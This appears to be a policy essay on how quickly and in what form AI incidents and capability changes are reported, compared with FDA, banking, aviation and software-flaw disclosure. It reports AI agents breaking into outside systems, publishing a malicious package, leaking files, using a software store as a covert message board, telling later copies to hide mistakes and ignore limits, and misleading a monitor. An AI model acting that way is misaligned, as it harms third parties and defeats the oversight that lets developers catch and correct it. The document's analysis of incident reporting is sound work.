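The lists did not go into MAUDE, the public database, so surgeons choosing between devices could not see the events, though the FDA could still count them. In *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019), a Kaiser Health News investigation, Jewett found that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents through the programme since 2016. Surgical staplers were among the worst cases. In 2016 the hidden database received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions,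 while MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, less than 1% of the total.

The FDA ended the programme in 2019, after the investigation, and released its records, which covered about 5.7 million incidents since 1999. It had also begun to recount reports about staplers and their staples, and said it had received more than 41,000 separate reports between 2011 and March 2018, including 366 reports of deaths. In 2021 it placed staplers for internal use in a stricter regulatory class.

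The FDA still runs a narrower scheme, which it introduced in August 2018. Manufacturers of eligible devices can combine malfunctions in a quarterly report if they involve the same device and the same problem. Each report must state how many events it covers, and the reports go into MAUDE. Deaths and serious injuries still need separate reports, and new types of device are generally ineligible for their first two years.

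These conditions would suit minor AI incidents. The old programme went wrong mainly because the public could not see the lists, and publishing them with a line for each event would have avoided most of the harm. The two-year rule is harder to copy because developers replace their models every few months, so few models would become eligible. A familiar fault in a new model also gives the public new information, because it shows that the developer has not fixed it. A regulator could instead allow summaries for a fault that the developer has already reported in full, and require a separate report whenever the fault appears in a new model or does more damage than before.

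### Three releases in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each published groups of incidents in the second half of 2026. The groups differ in how old the incidents were and how much detail the reports kept.

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, six days after it had identified all three break-ins and about three to four months after the earliest one. The report describes each incident separately. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public registry for the Python programming language, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. These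 separate accounts let readers compare how the models behaved, which a count of incidents would not have done. The report does not give the victims' names or the exact date of each break-in.

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misalignment. It had usually been slower to disclose such cases, and ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes its explanation that it had "often waited until we could collate several instances into one report". Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date OpenAI discovered each case, so the resulting delays are easy to calculate. The last column shows when each report would have been due under OpenAI's new target of 12 business days for cases that need a minor investigation, counting from discovery.

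| What the models did | Discovered | Age on 16 September | Due under a 12-day target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents shared files through public websites | 16 April | 153 days | 4 May |
| Used an exposed access key, then invented figures | 25 May | 114 days | 10 June |
| Uploaded files to the internet in order to cite them | 25 May | 114 days | 10 June |
| Used an internal software store as a message board | 25 May | 114 days | 10 June |
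| Told later copies of themselves to conceal mistakes | 9 July | 69 days | 27 July |
| Told later copies of themselves to ignore normal limits | 9 August | 38 days | 25 August |

The reports were 100 days old on average when published, more than twice the average wait under quarterly release. Some of that time went on investigation, but the three cases from 25 May were all the same age on publication, and they are unlikely to have needed exactly the same amount of work. One involved a single model looking up earnings figures, and another involved messages between many separate runs.

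Holding back the message board case probably did the most harm. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) identifies the software store as Artifactory, the product through which OpenAI's agents later escaped. A report on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, would have let other developers that used Artifactory check whether their own agents were doing the same as OpenAI's. It might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI already knew what the report would contain and did not stop its tests.

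Some of the events were discovered long after they happened. Fried and Sabin date the two uploads for citation to October 2025 and January 2026, so readers learned of the first about 11 months after it happened. OpenAI took more than half of that time to notice the upload, and faster publication could have shortened the delay by only 114 days.

The group was also an incomplete record. According to Financial Express, Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's agents had targeted two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May, nearly two months before the main attack. Because OpenAI chose which cases to publish, the monthly counts (one in April, three in May, one in July and one in August) are not reliable evidence of a trend.

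Anthropic's release of 9 October covered incidents it had found in late September, sorted into four types of behaviour with examples of each. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. Besides the university case, models submitted real forms, used access tokens to reach public data that normally costs money, and used link-shortening services to get round a limit on the length of web addresses. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations because some had asked it to.

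| | Anthropic, 30 July | OpenAI, 16 September | Anthropic, 9 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest known event | about 3 to 4 months | about 11 months | about 4 to 5 months |
| Time since discovery | 6 days | 38 to 153 days | 11 days for the police tip; the rest also found in late September |
| How the incidents appeared | One account for each break-in | One report for each kind of case | Four types, with examples |
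| Main detail withheld | Victims' names | How often such cases occur | Most organisations' names |

The July release served readers best because Anthropic published it soon after learning of the break-ins and described each one separately. The October release was nearly as quick but harder to use because it grouped incidents by type, which put a false tip to the police in the same group as an unfinished visa form.

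The Philadelphia police published some of the missing details. They gave the date of the false tip and said Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. They added that their system had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Victims who publish their own accounts can restore detail that a developer has removed, but readers can't count on this when the victim is a small company with no press office.

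### OpenAI's deadlines for single reports

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* moves the company away from reporting cases in batches. Staff assign each case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days for cases that are ready and within 12 for those that need a minor investigation. The third track, for complex cases, has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, and employees can go to senior leaders if their proposal to disclose a case is overruled.

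If OpenAI keeps to these targets, most readers will hear about minor cases within about two and a half weeks, compared with an average of 100 days for the first six. The targets are weaker if the count starts when staff assign a case to a track rather than when someone first notices it, because a case could then wait weeks to be assigned.

The third track has no timetable, yet it covers the cases that matter most to outsiders. It is generally for complex cases involving other organisations, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face incident there. OpenAI would therefore have a deadline for reporting that a model wrote a misleading summary inside its own systems, but not for reporting that one broke into another company. A victim may need time to repair its systems before the details become public,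 but OpenAI could still have a deadline for publishing a short notice without those details.

OpenAI's choice of cases could also mislead readers over time. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists the company's priorities as new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These priorities suit researchers who want to learn about new problems, but once OpenAI has described a kind of failure, later examples may no longer qualify. Published reports of that failure would then become rarer even if the failure became more common. A quarterly count of repeated cases would correct this with little extra work, and a total works well here because readers would already have a full description of the behaviour.

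### Searching old records

Many of these batches came from searches of old records, not from a decision to hold reports back. If incidents occur at a steady rate, those found by a search of the past year will be six months old on average, even if the developer publishes them the next day. The arithmetic is the same as for periodic release, but here the developer has to search more often to reduce the delay, because a publication deadline won't shorten it.

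Anthropic's experience also shows how hard it is to know when such a search is finished. Its July scan of about 141,000 runs missed a set of records of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged.

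This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That wording did not rule out less serious cases, some of which Anthropic disclosed a few weeks later.

An AI search of the records can miss incidents. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitoring tools on the known break-ins, they missed the one by Claude Mythos 5. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Such a search may therefore be worst at finding the incidents in which a model's own account is most misleading, so its total is best read as a minimum.

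If Anthropic had waited for the larger search before publishing, it would have had four incidents to report instead of three and a better explanation of them. In July it described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than failures of alignment, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said its wish to publish quickly had limited the first analysis.

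Even so, publishing in July was the better choice. Waiting would have delayed three reports by more than a month to add a fourth, and the July post encouraged other developers to search their own records. Anthropic also said the post reflected its current understanding and would be updated.

A developer partway through a long search of its records should publish serious incidents as it finds them, along with the share of the records it has searched and how it chose where to start. If it has found three incidents in a random fifth of the records, readers can expect about 12 more. If it started with the riskiest tests, they should expect fewer.

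Batches of incidents found in old records should shrink as developers monitor their systems continuously. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had extended its monitoring to most internal use of its most capable agents. If this works, incidents from 2027 should reach readers within days or weeks of occurring. Another large batch of old cases would then suggest that the monitoring had failed.

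### When repeated events count as one

A large search also turns up the same behaviour many times. By September, Anthropic had counted seven runs and four incidents. OpenAI treated 27 altered summaries as one case. Anthropic's models sent 20 visa forms to the State Department. Counting each instance instead of grouping them can change a total by a factor of 20 or more, so developers should write down a counting rule beforehand.

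One workable rule is to count a single act that reaches several victims as one incident, although every victim needs a warning. Repeated acts also count as one incident if they have the same cause and target and the developer did not yet know about the first when the others occurred.

Under this rule, the malicious package is one incident with 15 affected systems, and the four runs against one company are one incident with four events. The visa forms are one incident with 20 events, because Anthropic learned of them only in late September. If Anthropic had noticed the single May form at the time, the 19 from August would count as a second, more worrying incident, because the company would have had three months to prevent them.

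Grouping incidents by the models' purpose can hide a weakness the incidents share. OpenAI put the October and January uploads in one report because in both cases the models uploaded files to have something to cite. It described the agents that shared files in April in a separate report. In all three cases, models moved files from a test to a public website without permission. A researcher measuring how often models leak files should therefore count three events, even though the two reports cover different reasons for the leaks.

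The unit also affects how much can be inferred from a rate. Anthropic's July scan found six runs with break-ins. If the six were independent, the average for a similar set of runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13. If only the three incidents were independent, the range would be about 0.6 to 9, which is far wider in proportion. Even three may be too many, because all the break-ins happened in tests that the same contractor had built and left connected to the internet. Anthropic therefore had something closer to one observation for estimating how often a contractor makes that mistake.

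A report on repeated events should therefore give the number of events, victims and separate causes, and the dates of the first and last events. A developer that changes its counting rule should also recalculate its earlier figures. Otherwise, a fall from 20 incidents to one might reflect only a change in how it counts visa forms.

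## Reports that cover several developers or parties

Developers may be more candid when their reports are pooled, but pooling hides which developer did what. A joint report by the parties to one incident may be more complete than separate ones, but it can't appear until every party has contributed.

Developers have less to lose by describing their mistakes in full if they won't be named. Arnold and Llerena therefore favour letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for having looked for problems. Combined reports can also reveal a fault that several developers share. If three developers hire the same contractor and its mistake leads to a break-in at each, each sees one odd event, but whoever collects the reports can see that all three have the same cause. Something similar happened in 2026, when one contractor's tests led to break-ins by both Anthropic's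 and Google's models.

### Anonymity among four developers

Suppose developer A has nine incidents in a year, and B, C and D have one each. A joint report that doesn't attribute incidents to developers gives a total of 12, or an average of three per developer. A reader who knows nothing else will think A has a third as many incidents as it really has, and that the others have three times as many. Customers can't tell which developer to avoid. A also has less reason to improve, because preventing one incident lowers the average by only a quarter of an incident, and each rival gets as much credit as A does.

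Customers may be better off with named reports even if names make developers less candid. If developer A admitted only three of its nine incidents and the others admitted all of theirs, customers would still see that A had the worst record. An engineer looking for causes would prefer to have all 12 descriptions, even without names.

In a group this small, readers may also work out who the report is about. Suppose it describes a break-in that happened in May, during a test that an outside contractor ran. The table shows how the probabilities change as a reader adds facts from other sources.

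| What the reader learns | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The anonymous report | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| D runs all its own tests | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| C has told investors it had no break-ins | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B had suspended its tests in May | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reader starts at 25% only if all four developers seem equally likely to be the one involved. If A ran half of all such tests, 50% would be a better starting point. C's denial is the hardest problem for a regulator, because developers with clean records want people to know it, and each denial casts more suspicion on those who stay silent. Totals have the same weakness. If B, C and D each publish their own count of one, anyone can subtract three from the total of 12 and learn that A had nine.

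Statistical offices commonly withhold a figure if fewer than three companies contributed to it or one company accounts for most of it. Such a rule would protect A, whose incidents make up three quarters of the total, but would leave the regulator with very little to publish.

California will soon face this problem. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish "anonymized and aggregated information" each year about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. The first report is due to the Legislature on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's list of official reports. If the office reviews an incident just after one report, it will not cover that incident until the next report, almost a year later.

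The law covers few developers and defines an incident narrowly, so the annual total may be very small. If the total were one, people would try to guess which developer was involved. The office could make the developer harder to identify by describing causes, failed safeguards and repairs, but leaving out months, contractors and product features. Legislators deciding whether to change the law mostly need to know the causes anyway.

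### The Federal Reserve's discount window

Banking provides much better evidence on what happens when an authority publishes totals but withholds names. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, makes short-term loans to banks through its discount window. A bank that borrows there may look as if nobody else will lend to it, and worried depositors may then withdraw their money. This makes banks reluctant to borrow there, and economists call that reluctance stigma.

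From 2003 to 2010, the Fed routinely published only totals for its discount window loans. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required it to name each borrower after about two years. American Banker's *Fed Reveals Which Banks Borrowed from Discount Window* describes this delay as a compromise. The reasoning is that after two years the information should be too old to have much effect on what markets think of a bank, according to Beyhaghi and Gerlach's *Adverse Selection in Central Bank Lending* (2023). The Federal Reserve's *Quarterly Transaction Data* now lists each loan's borrower, dates, interest rate and collateral. Stanley Fischer, then the Fed's vice-chair, expected the delay to limit the damage but still thought naming borrowers would add to the stigma of borrowing, according to Central Banking's *Fischer raises concern over 'stigma' around Fed loans*.

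Publishing the names of borrowers soon after they borrow can cause harm. During the Great Depression, an official of the House of Representatives published partial lists of banks that had secretly borrowed from another government lender. Beyhaghi and Gerlach cite Anbil (2018), who found that depositors withdrew more money from the listed banks than from borrowers whose names stayed secret. They also cite Vossmeyer (2019), who found that banks became reluctant to borrow from that lender again, which reduced the supply of credit.

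Naming banks years later seems to do much less harm. In March 2011, after news organisations had sued for the records, the Fed had to name the banks that borrowed from it during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures* (Kleymenova, 2013, preliminary draft) compared these borrowers with similar banks that had not borrowed. Over four days the borrowers' shares gained about 1.1% relative to the others, and their new bonds later carried yields 1.16 percentage points lower. However, banks whose shares still traded in 2011 had survived the crisis, so investors may have taken the news as evidence that the loans worked. Naming failing banks might have had a very different effect. The records must also have been hard to use, because, according to American Banker's *No Shame in Discount Window Borrowing Years After the Fact*, the Fed released them as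 more than 800 PDF files on a disk.

Although investors reacted well, the borrowers later held more liquid assets and fewer risky ones. Kleymenova interprets this as an attempt to avoid needing the discount window again. That is a drawback for the Fed, which wants sound banks to borrow when they need to. An AI regulator would welcome it if the prospect of being named led developers to test more carefully. It should worry only if they searched less for incidents or reported fewer of those they found.

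Withholding names has not removed banks' fear of borrowing from the Fed's discount window. Beyhaghi and Gerlach studied 42,726 loans made from 2003 to 2019 and found no sign that investors or bank supervisors punished borrowers. Yet during the financial crisis, 13 eligible banks avoided the window and paid more for loans on otherwise the same terms from another Fed programme. Beyhaghi and Gerlach suggest that secrecy may itself sustain the fear, because banks can't see that others have borrowed without being punished. Similarly, a developer that never learns what happened to rivals who reported incidents may overestimate the penalty for reporting its own.

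Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar (2024), in *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*, found that banks were still avoiding the discount window between 2014 and 2024. They looked for banks that borrowed overnight from other banks at rates above the window's. In the year after First Republic Bank failed in May 2023, small US banks did this for more than half their overnight borrowing in that market, paying 0.13 percentage points more than the window's rate. Lack of collateral does not explain this. During the turmoil of March 2023, banks that paid the higher rates could on average have borrowed three quarters of the money from the window against collateral they had already placed there.

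The two studies differ on whether borrowing from the window is a bad sign. In Beyhaghi and Gerlach's data, borrowers defaulted about three times as often as other banks. In the more recent data of Armantier and colleagues, borrowers were less likely to fail than a typical bank, and banks that paid extra to avoid the window were at higher risk. If the later result holds, avoiding the window would have been the warning sign, and readers of the published totals could not have seen it.

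Stigma may not fully explain why banks avoid the discount window. Hal Scott, a legal scholar, objects that nobody has thoroughly compared its terms with those of the alternatives, so banks may avoid it for ordinary commercial reasons. In American Banker's *Fed's Bowman sets her sights on discount window reform*, Michelle Bowman, a senior Fed official, blames higher borrowing costs as well as disclosure.

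### Working out who borrowed

For years the Fed's weekly figures on its lending to banks included a total for each of its 12 districts. When lending jumped in a district with only a few large banks, readers could narrow down which bank had borrowed. Beyhaghi and Gerlach looked for signs that investors used the figures this way and found none. Share prices did not react to the weekly figures, even for the largest banks in a district with unusual lending.

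In 2020, the Fed still saw enough risk to stop publishing district totals for the discount window. Kelly (2024), a researcher at Yale, argues that the Fed's weekly reports still reveal borrowers, because readers can estimate the loans from the regional data they include. He adds in Sablik (2024), *Central Bank Lending Lessons from the 2023 Bank Crisis*, that medium-sized and larger banks are the most exposed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the price evidence, which ends in 2019. Investors probably study such figures more closely during a panic, and banks may avoid the window for fear of exposure even when nobody is studying the figures.

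The 2023 banking crisis showed that a published total can mislead readers and still expose the company behind it. Borrowing at the Federal Reserve's discount window rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March to $152.9 billion six days later, which looked like trouble across the banking system. First Republic failed on 1 May, and that week's figures showed borrowing falling from $73.9 billion to $5.3 billion (Kitco, *Fed data shows failed bank First Republic was key central bank borrower*, 2023). Readers could infer that First Republic had probably accounted for most of the $73.9 billion. The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by a bankers' association, later confirmed from records naming the borrowers that First Republic had done most of the borrowing that spring.

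Healthier banks therefore attracted some of the suspicion that First Republic deserved. The same could happen to developers B, C and D. If A stopped testing for three months and the industry's total fell sharply, readers would identify A, but by then its rivals would have shared the blame for a year.

An AI regulator could also release names after a delay, but two years is too long. If the value of a finding halves every 180 days, about half remains after six months but only 6% after two years. Many of the models involved would also be out of use by then. A six-month delay would still give a developer time to fix the fault before customers saw its name, and would let rivals find out how the market treats a developer that reports.

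### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation provides the strongest case for removing names. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

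The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. Its analysts read each report, call the author if they need more detail, and remove any identifying information before adding the report to a public database. They can also alert the FAA or an airport to an urgent hazard without naming the person who reported it.

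To encourage pilots to report safety problems to NASA, the FAA does not use their reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The programme has received about two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary and some people have more reason to report than others.

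AI developers could not copy all of NASA's aviation reporting system. There are several hundred thousand pilots, so an anonymous report rarely identifies its author, but a few facts may be enough to identify which of four developers a report describes. NASA also takes reports from individuals, not airlines. An AI version would therefore work better if it took reports from developers' engineers and contractors, who know about failures that their employers might not want to share. It would need a neutral recipient, and employers would have to be barred from punishing people who report.

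When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes the airline's name. Pilots' confidential reports mostly concern errors and near misses that might otherwise go unreported. The same division would suit AI. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital's computers should report under its own name, while an engineer who noticed that a test had been left open to the internet, with no harm done, could report in confidence.

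### Sharing among developers

Developers already have a private arrangement for sharing some of this information. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or detect attacks.

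The Forum wants to keep this exchange separate from legal reporting, because it expects companies to share less if sharing could create a duty to report. That is reasonable if the duty would come from the sharing itself. But a developer that tells other members about an incident should still have to file any report the law already requires, by the original deadline.

The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements in its first year, but outsiders can do little to check this. The Future of Life Institute, which grades developers on their safety practices, found it unclear how members implemented and used the agreement. It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shared incident data with other companies. The Forum could publish how many warnings its members exchanged each quarter and how many led to a fix. If the numbers were large enough,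 publishing them would reveal no secrets.

Such a pool does not directly inform customers or the owners of systems that agents have entered. A developer outside the group may not hear about an incident either, even if it uses the same contractor.

### Following a rival's bad news

Developers can also get some of the protection of a pooled report without a formal arrangement, by publishing bad news soon after a rival does. In *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (1995), Dye and Sridhar explain how one firm's disclosure can lead others to disclose. If managers in the same industry tend to learn things at around the same time, one firm's disclosure makes investors suspect that the other firms know something too, and investors become less forgiving of those firms' silence.

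In the earlier model of firms worth between 0 and 100, investors pay about 41 for a silent firm if they think there is a 50% chance that its manager knows its value. If a rival's disclosure raises that chance to 90%, they pay about 24. A manager who knows that the firm is worth 30 would have stayed silent before but will now disclose, while one whose firm is worth 20 will still stay silent. The disclosures that follow a rival's are therefore likely to contain moderately bad news, while the worst news stays hidden.

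Tse and Tucker (2010), in *Within-Industry Timing of Earnings Warnings*, found that a company was more likely to warn of poor earnings soon after others in its industry had done so. A manager who warns alone may look incompetent, but can blame conditions in the industry if several rivals have already warned. This would also explain why good news does not cluster in the same way, since managers gain little by sharing credit.

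This motive differs from waiting for bad market news, because here the manager is reacting to rivals' disclosures. A deadline that starts when each developer discovers an incident would give managers less room to follow their rivals. A pooled report with one publication date would have the opposite effect, because every developer would release its bad news alongside the others'.

### One incident, several parties

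When an agent escapes from a test and enters another company's systems, no single party knows everything that happened. The developer has the agent's records, but an outside evaluator may know more about how the test was set up, and only the affected company can say what the intrusion did to its business. A joint report can combine this information.

The developer should be responsible for reporting to the authorities, because it chose to run the model and can require its evaluator by contract to hand over records. But whoever notices the incident first should warn the others at once. An evaluator may hesitate to act without the developer's approval, so the contract should allow it to contact the affected company and the authorities directly. The affected company should be free to tell its customers without anyone's permission.

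Separate reports can make one event look like several. In September 2023, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, or about five for each (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). Its editors link the reports to incidents, so readers can still count the incidents correctly. A regulator that only added up notices from developers, evaluators and victims could count the same incident several times.

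Software security gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, called a CVE number, that everyone can cite. An authority could likewise assign a number to an AI incident when it receives the first notice and ask the other parties to quote it. This would prevent much of the double counting that occurs when several parties report the same incident, without forcing them to agree on a single text. If they do write a joint report, each should sign the part it can vouch for and state where it disagrees, because a compromise may leave out the point that matters most to readers.

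A joint report has to wait for its slowest contributor. Suppose each of *n* parties needs 10 days on average to finish its part, with independent and exponentially distributed times. The average wait for the last one is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) days.

A joint report takes about 18 days on average with three parties and 24.5 with six. The quickest of three parties finishes after about three days on average, so a rule that allowed only a joint report would make readers wait about 15 more days. The delay could be much longer if a party with something to hide refused to finish.

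In the Hugging Face case, the affected company warned its users on 16 July, before OpenAI's full report was ready. Waiting for that report would have delayed the warning by 41 days.

### Fixed dates for software flaws

People who find flaws in software have faced the same problem for decades. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to write a fix, called a patch, before publishing the details. Finders often set a date in advance so that the maker can't postpone publication indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles such reports, normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the maker. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws, allows 90 days. If the maker finishes the patch on time, Project Zero usually allows another 30 days for users to install it.

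*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a software maker decides when to release a patch. Because customers bear part of the damage from an attack, the maker patches later than would be best for everyone. A deadline for publishing the vulnerability makes it patch sooner, but immediate publication isn't ideal because it exposes customers to attack before they have a patch.

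Evidence supports both parts of the argument. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that makers had fixed about 93% of the 376 flaws it sent them under its deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Project Zero's figures have no comparison group, and large software companies may have become faster for other reasons. But *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) found that full public disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more systems, although the total volume of attacks did not rise.

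A long private period also becomes harder to manage as more companies join. Researchers told chipmakers in June 2017 about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most modern processors. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but had to do so on 3 January because outsiders began to guess the problem from changes to public software code. The companies had not told several smaller cloud providers, which then had to protect their customers with no time to prepare.

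The case for secrecy is weaker for most AI incidents than for unpatched software flaws. Details of a flaw can help attackers, but few attackers gain anything from knowing that an agent entered a certain company's server last month. If the agent used a flaw that others could still exploit, the report can leave it out until the software's maker has issued a patch, as OpenAI did at first with JFrog's software, and the rest can be published without delay.

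In 2025 Project Zero began a trial that is a useful model for joint reports. About a week after telling a maker about a flaw, it publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of its report and the date its deadline expires, but no technical details. After an AI incident, the developer could publish a short notice with the incident's number, the parties involved and a date for the joint report. If one party had not finished by then, the others would publish without it and say whose contribution was missing.

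## Reporting changes in what models can do

A change in what a model can do often has no definite date, unlike an agent's break-in to a server, which happens at a specific time even if nobody notices until later. A model improves over weeks of training while its developer saves many versions, and engineers could reasonably disagree about which was the first that could attack a well-defended system. A model can also become more capable after training, when its developer gives it better tools or lets it work for longer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and keeps a log of changes to its safety report on the model (OpenAI, 2026). On 29 September it added an appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI says the agents build on existing abilities, but readers may still want to know what Astra can do when it works around the clock.

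The victims of an incident may notice something and complain. But a new ability has no effect outside the company until somebody uses it, so the developer usually has to find it by testing.

### How testing limits what a developer can report

Suppose a developer tests for a dangerous ability every 30 days, and each test has a 60% chance of revealing the ability in a model that has it. On average, the ability appears 15 days before the next test, and tests that miss it add another 20 days, so the developer learns of it after about 35 days. Cutting the reporting deadline from three days to one would let readers learn of the ability two days sooner, while testing every 15 days would let them learn of it about 17 days sooner. A developer that never tests would have nothing to report under either deadline.

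A test can miss an ability because the result depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured ability also depended heavily on how METR scored the tests. METR had unusually good access, including the model's unedited reasoning, so more access alone would not have settled how capable the model was. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication.

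A capability change, unlike a break-in, is partly good news for the developer, which can sell a more capable model. The developer may therefore announce the new ability sooner than it describes the danger. A useful report would give the test results and conditions so that readers can judge both the ability and the danger.

### Reports at release

The most common rule requires developers to report by the time they release a model. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially updated one. According to METR's guide to the new laws, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois have similar rules. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to send the AI Office a fuller report before they put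 the model on the European market. This report must cover the model's capabilities and safeguards, and explain why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. The developer has to publish a summary only if that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

When a developer reports test results at a model's release, outsiders can easily check the release date, and customers get the results when they first have to decide whether to use the model. But the report comes too late for people exposed to risks inside the company. In January 2025, METR set out three such risks that don't depend on a public release: somebody may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue aims its developer never intended.

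The gap between internal use and release can be long. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Some models are never released. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has deactivated the unnamed model that played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. A rule that required reports only at release would never have covered that model.

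A developer can exploit such a rule by keeping a model for its own use, or by describing a new version as a minor update. Even a developer that does neither may write a poor report, because staff have to finish it while the company is rushing to launch. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the chemical and biological sections of several release reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting such tests, and found that every report fell short somewhere. Common gaps were missing examples of the test material and incomplete accounts of elicitation. Without a full account of elicitation, readers can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. The study does not show that haste caused the gaps, and developers have good reason to keep some test questions about weapons private.

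### Reports at a threshold

A threshold rule requires a report when the resources used to train a model or the model's abilities reach a set level, whether or not the developer plans to release the model.

Under the EU's AI Act, the amount of computation used to train a model determines when its developer must first notify the Commission. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) poses a systemic risk. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing needs in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The Commission then learns that a large model is coming but very little about what it will be able to do.

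A developer could stay under this threshold by undercounting operations or by getting more ability from fewer of them. The second is ordinary technical progress, so a fixed threshold will gradually exclude more of the models that matter. The AI Office can reduce the problem by bringing a model below the threshold under the rules, as METR's guide notes, but it first has to know that the model is dangerous. SB 53 uses a figure ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, to decide which developers it covers.

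OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for what models can do. Under this policy, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. It then needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

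Outsiders learn much more from this threshold than from a count of operations, because it describes a specific danger. But the developer decides which systems count as well defended and how many count as "many". It can delay the report by testing rarely, making little effort to elicit the model's abilities, or asking for more proof before it accepts a worrying result. Readers also don't learn about progress between thresholds, because a model that barely reaches one level gets the same label as a model that almost reaches the next.

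### The dates for GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, which it did in stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. It said it had come to this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The announcement came on a Friday, but OpenAI made it within a day of reaching its conclusion, so it is very unlikely that the company delayed the news to attract less attention.

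On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary. After further evaluations, OpenAI made the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model with a safety report, *Safety overview* (2026). A limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

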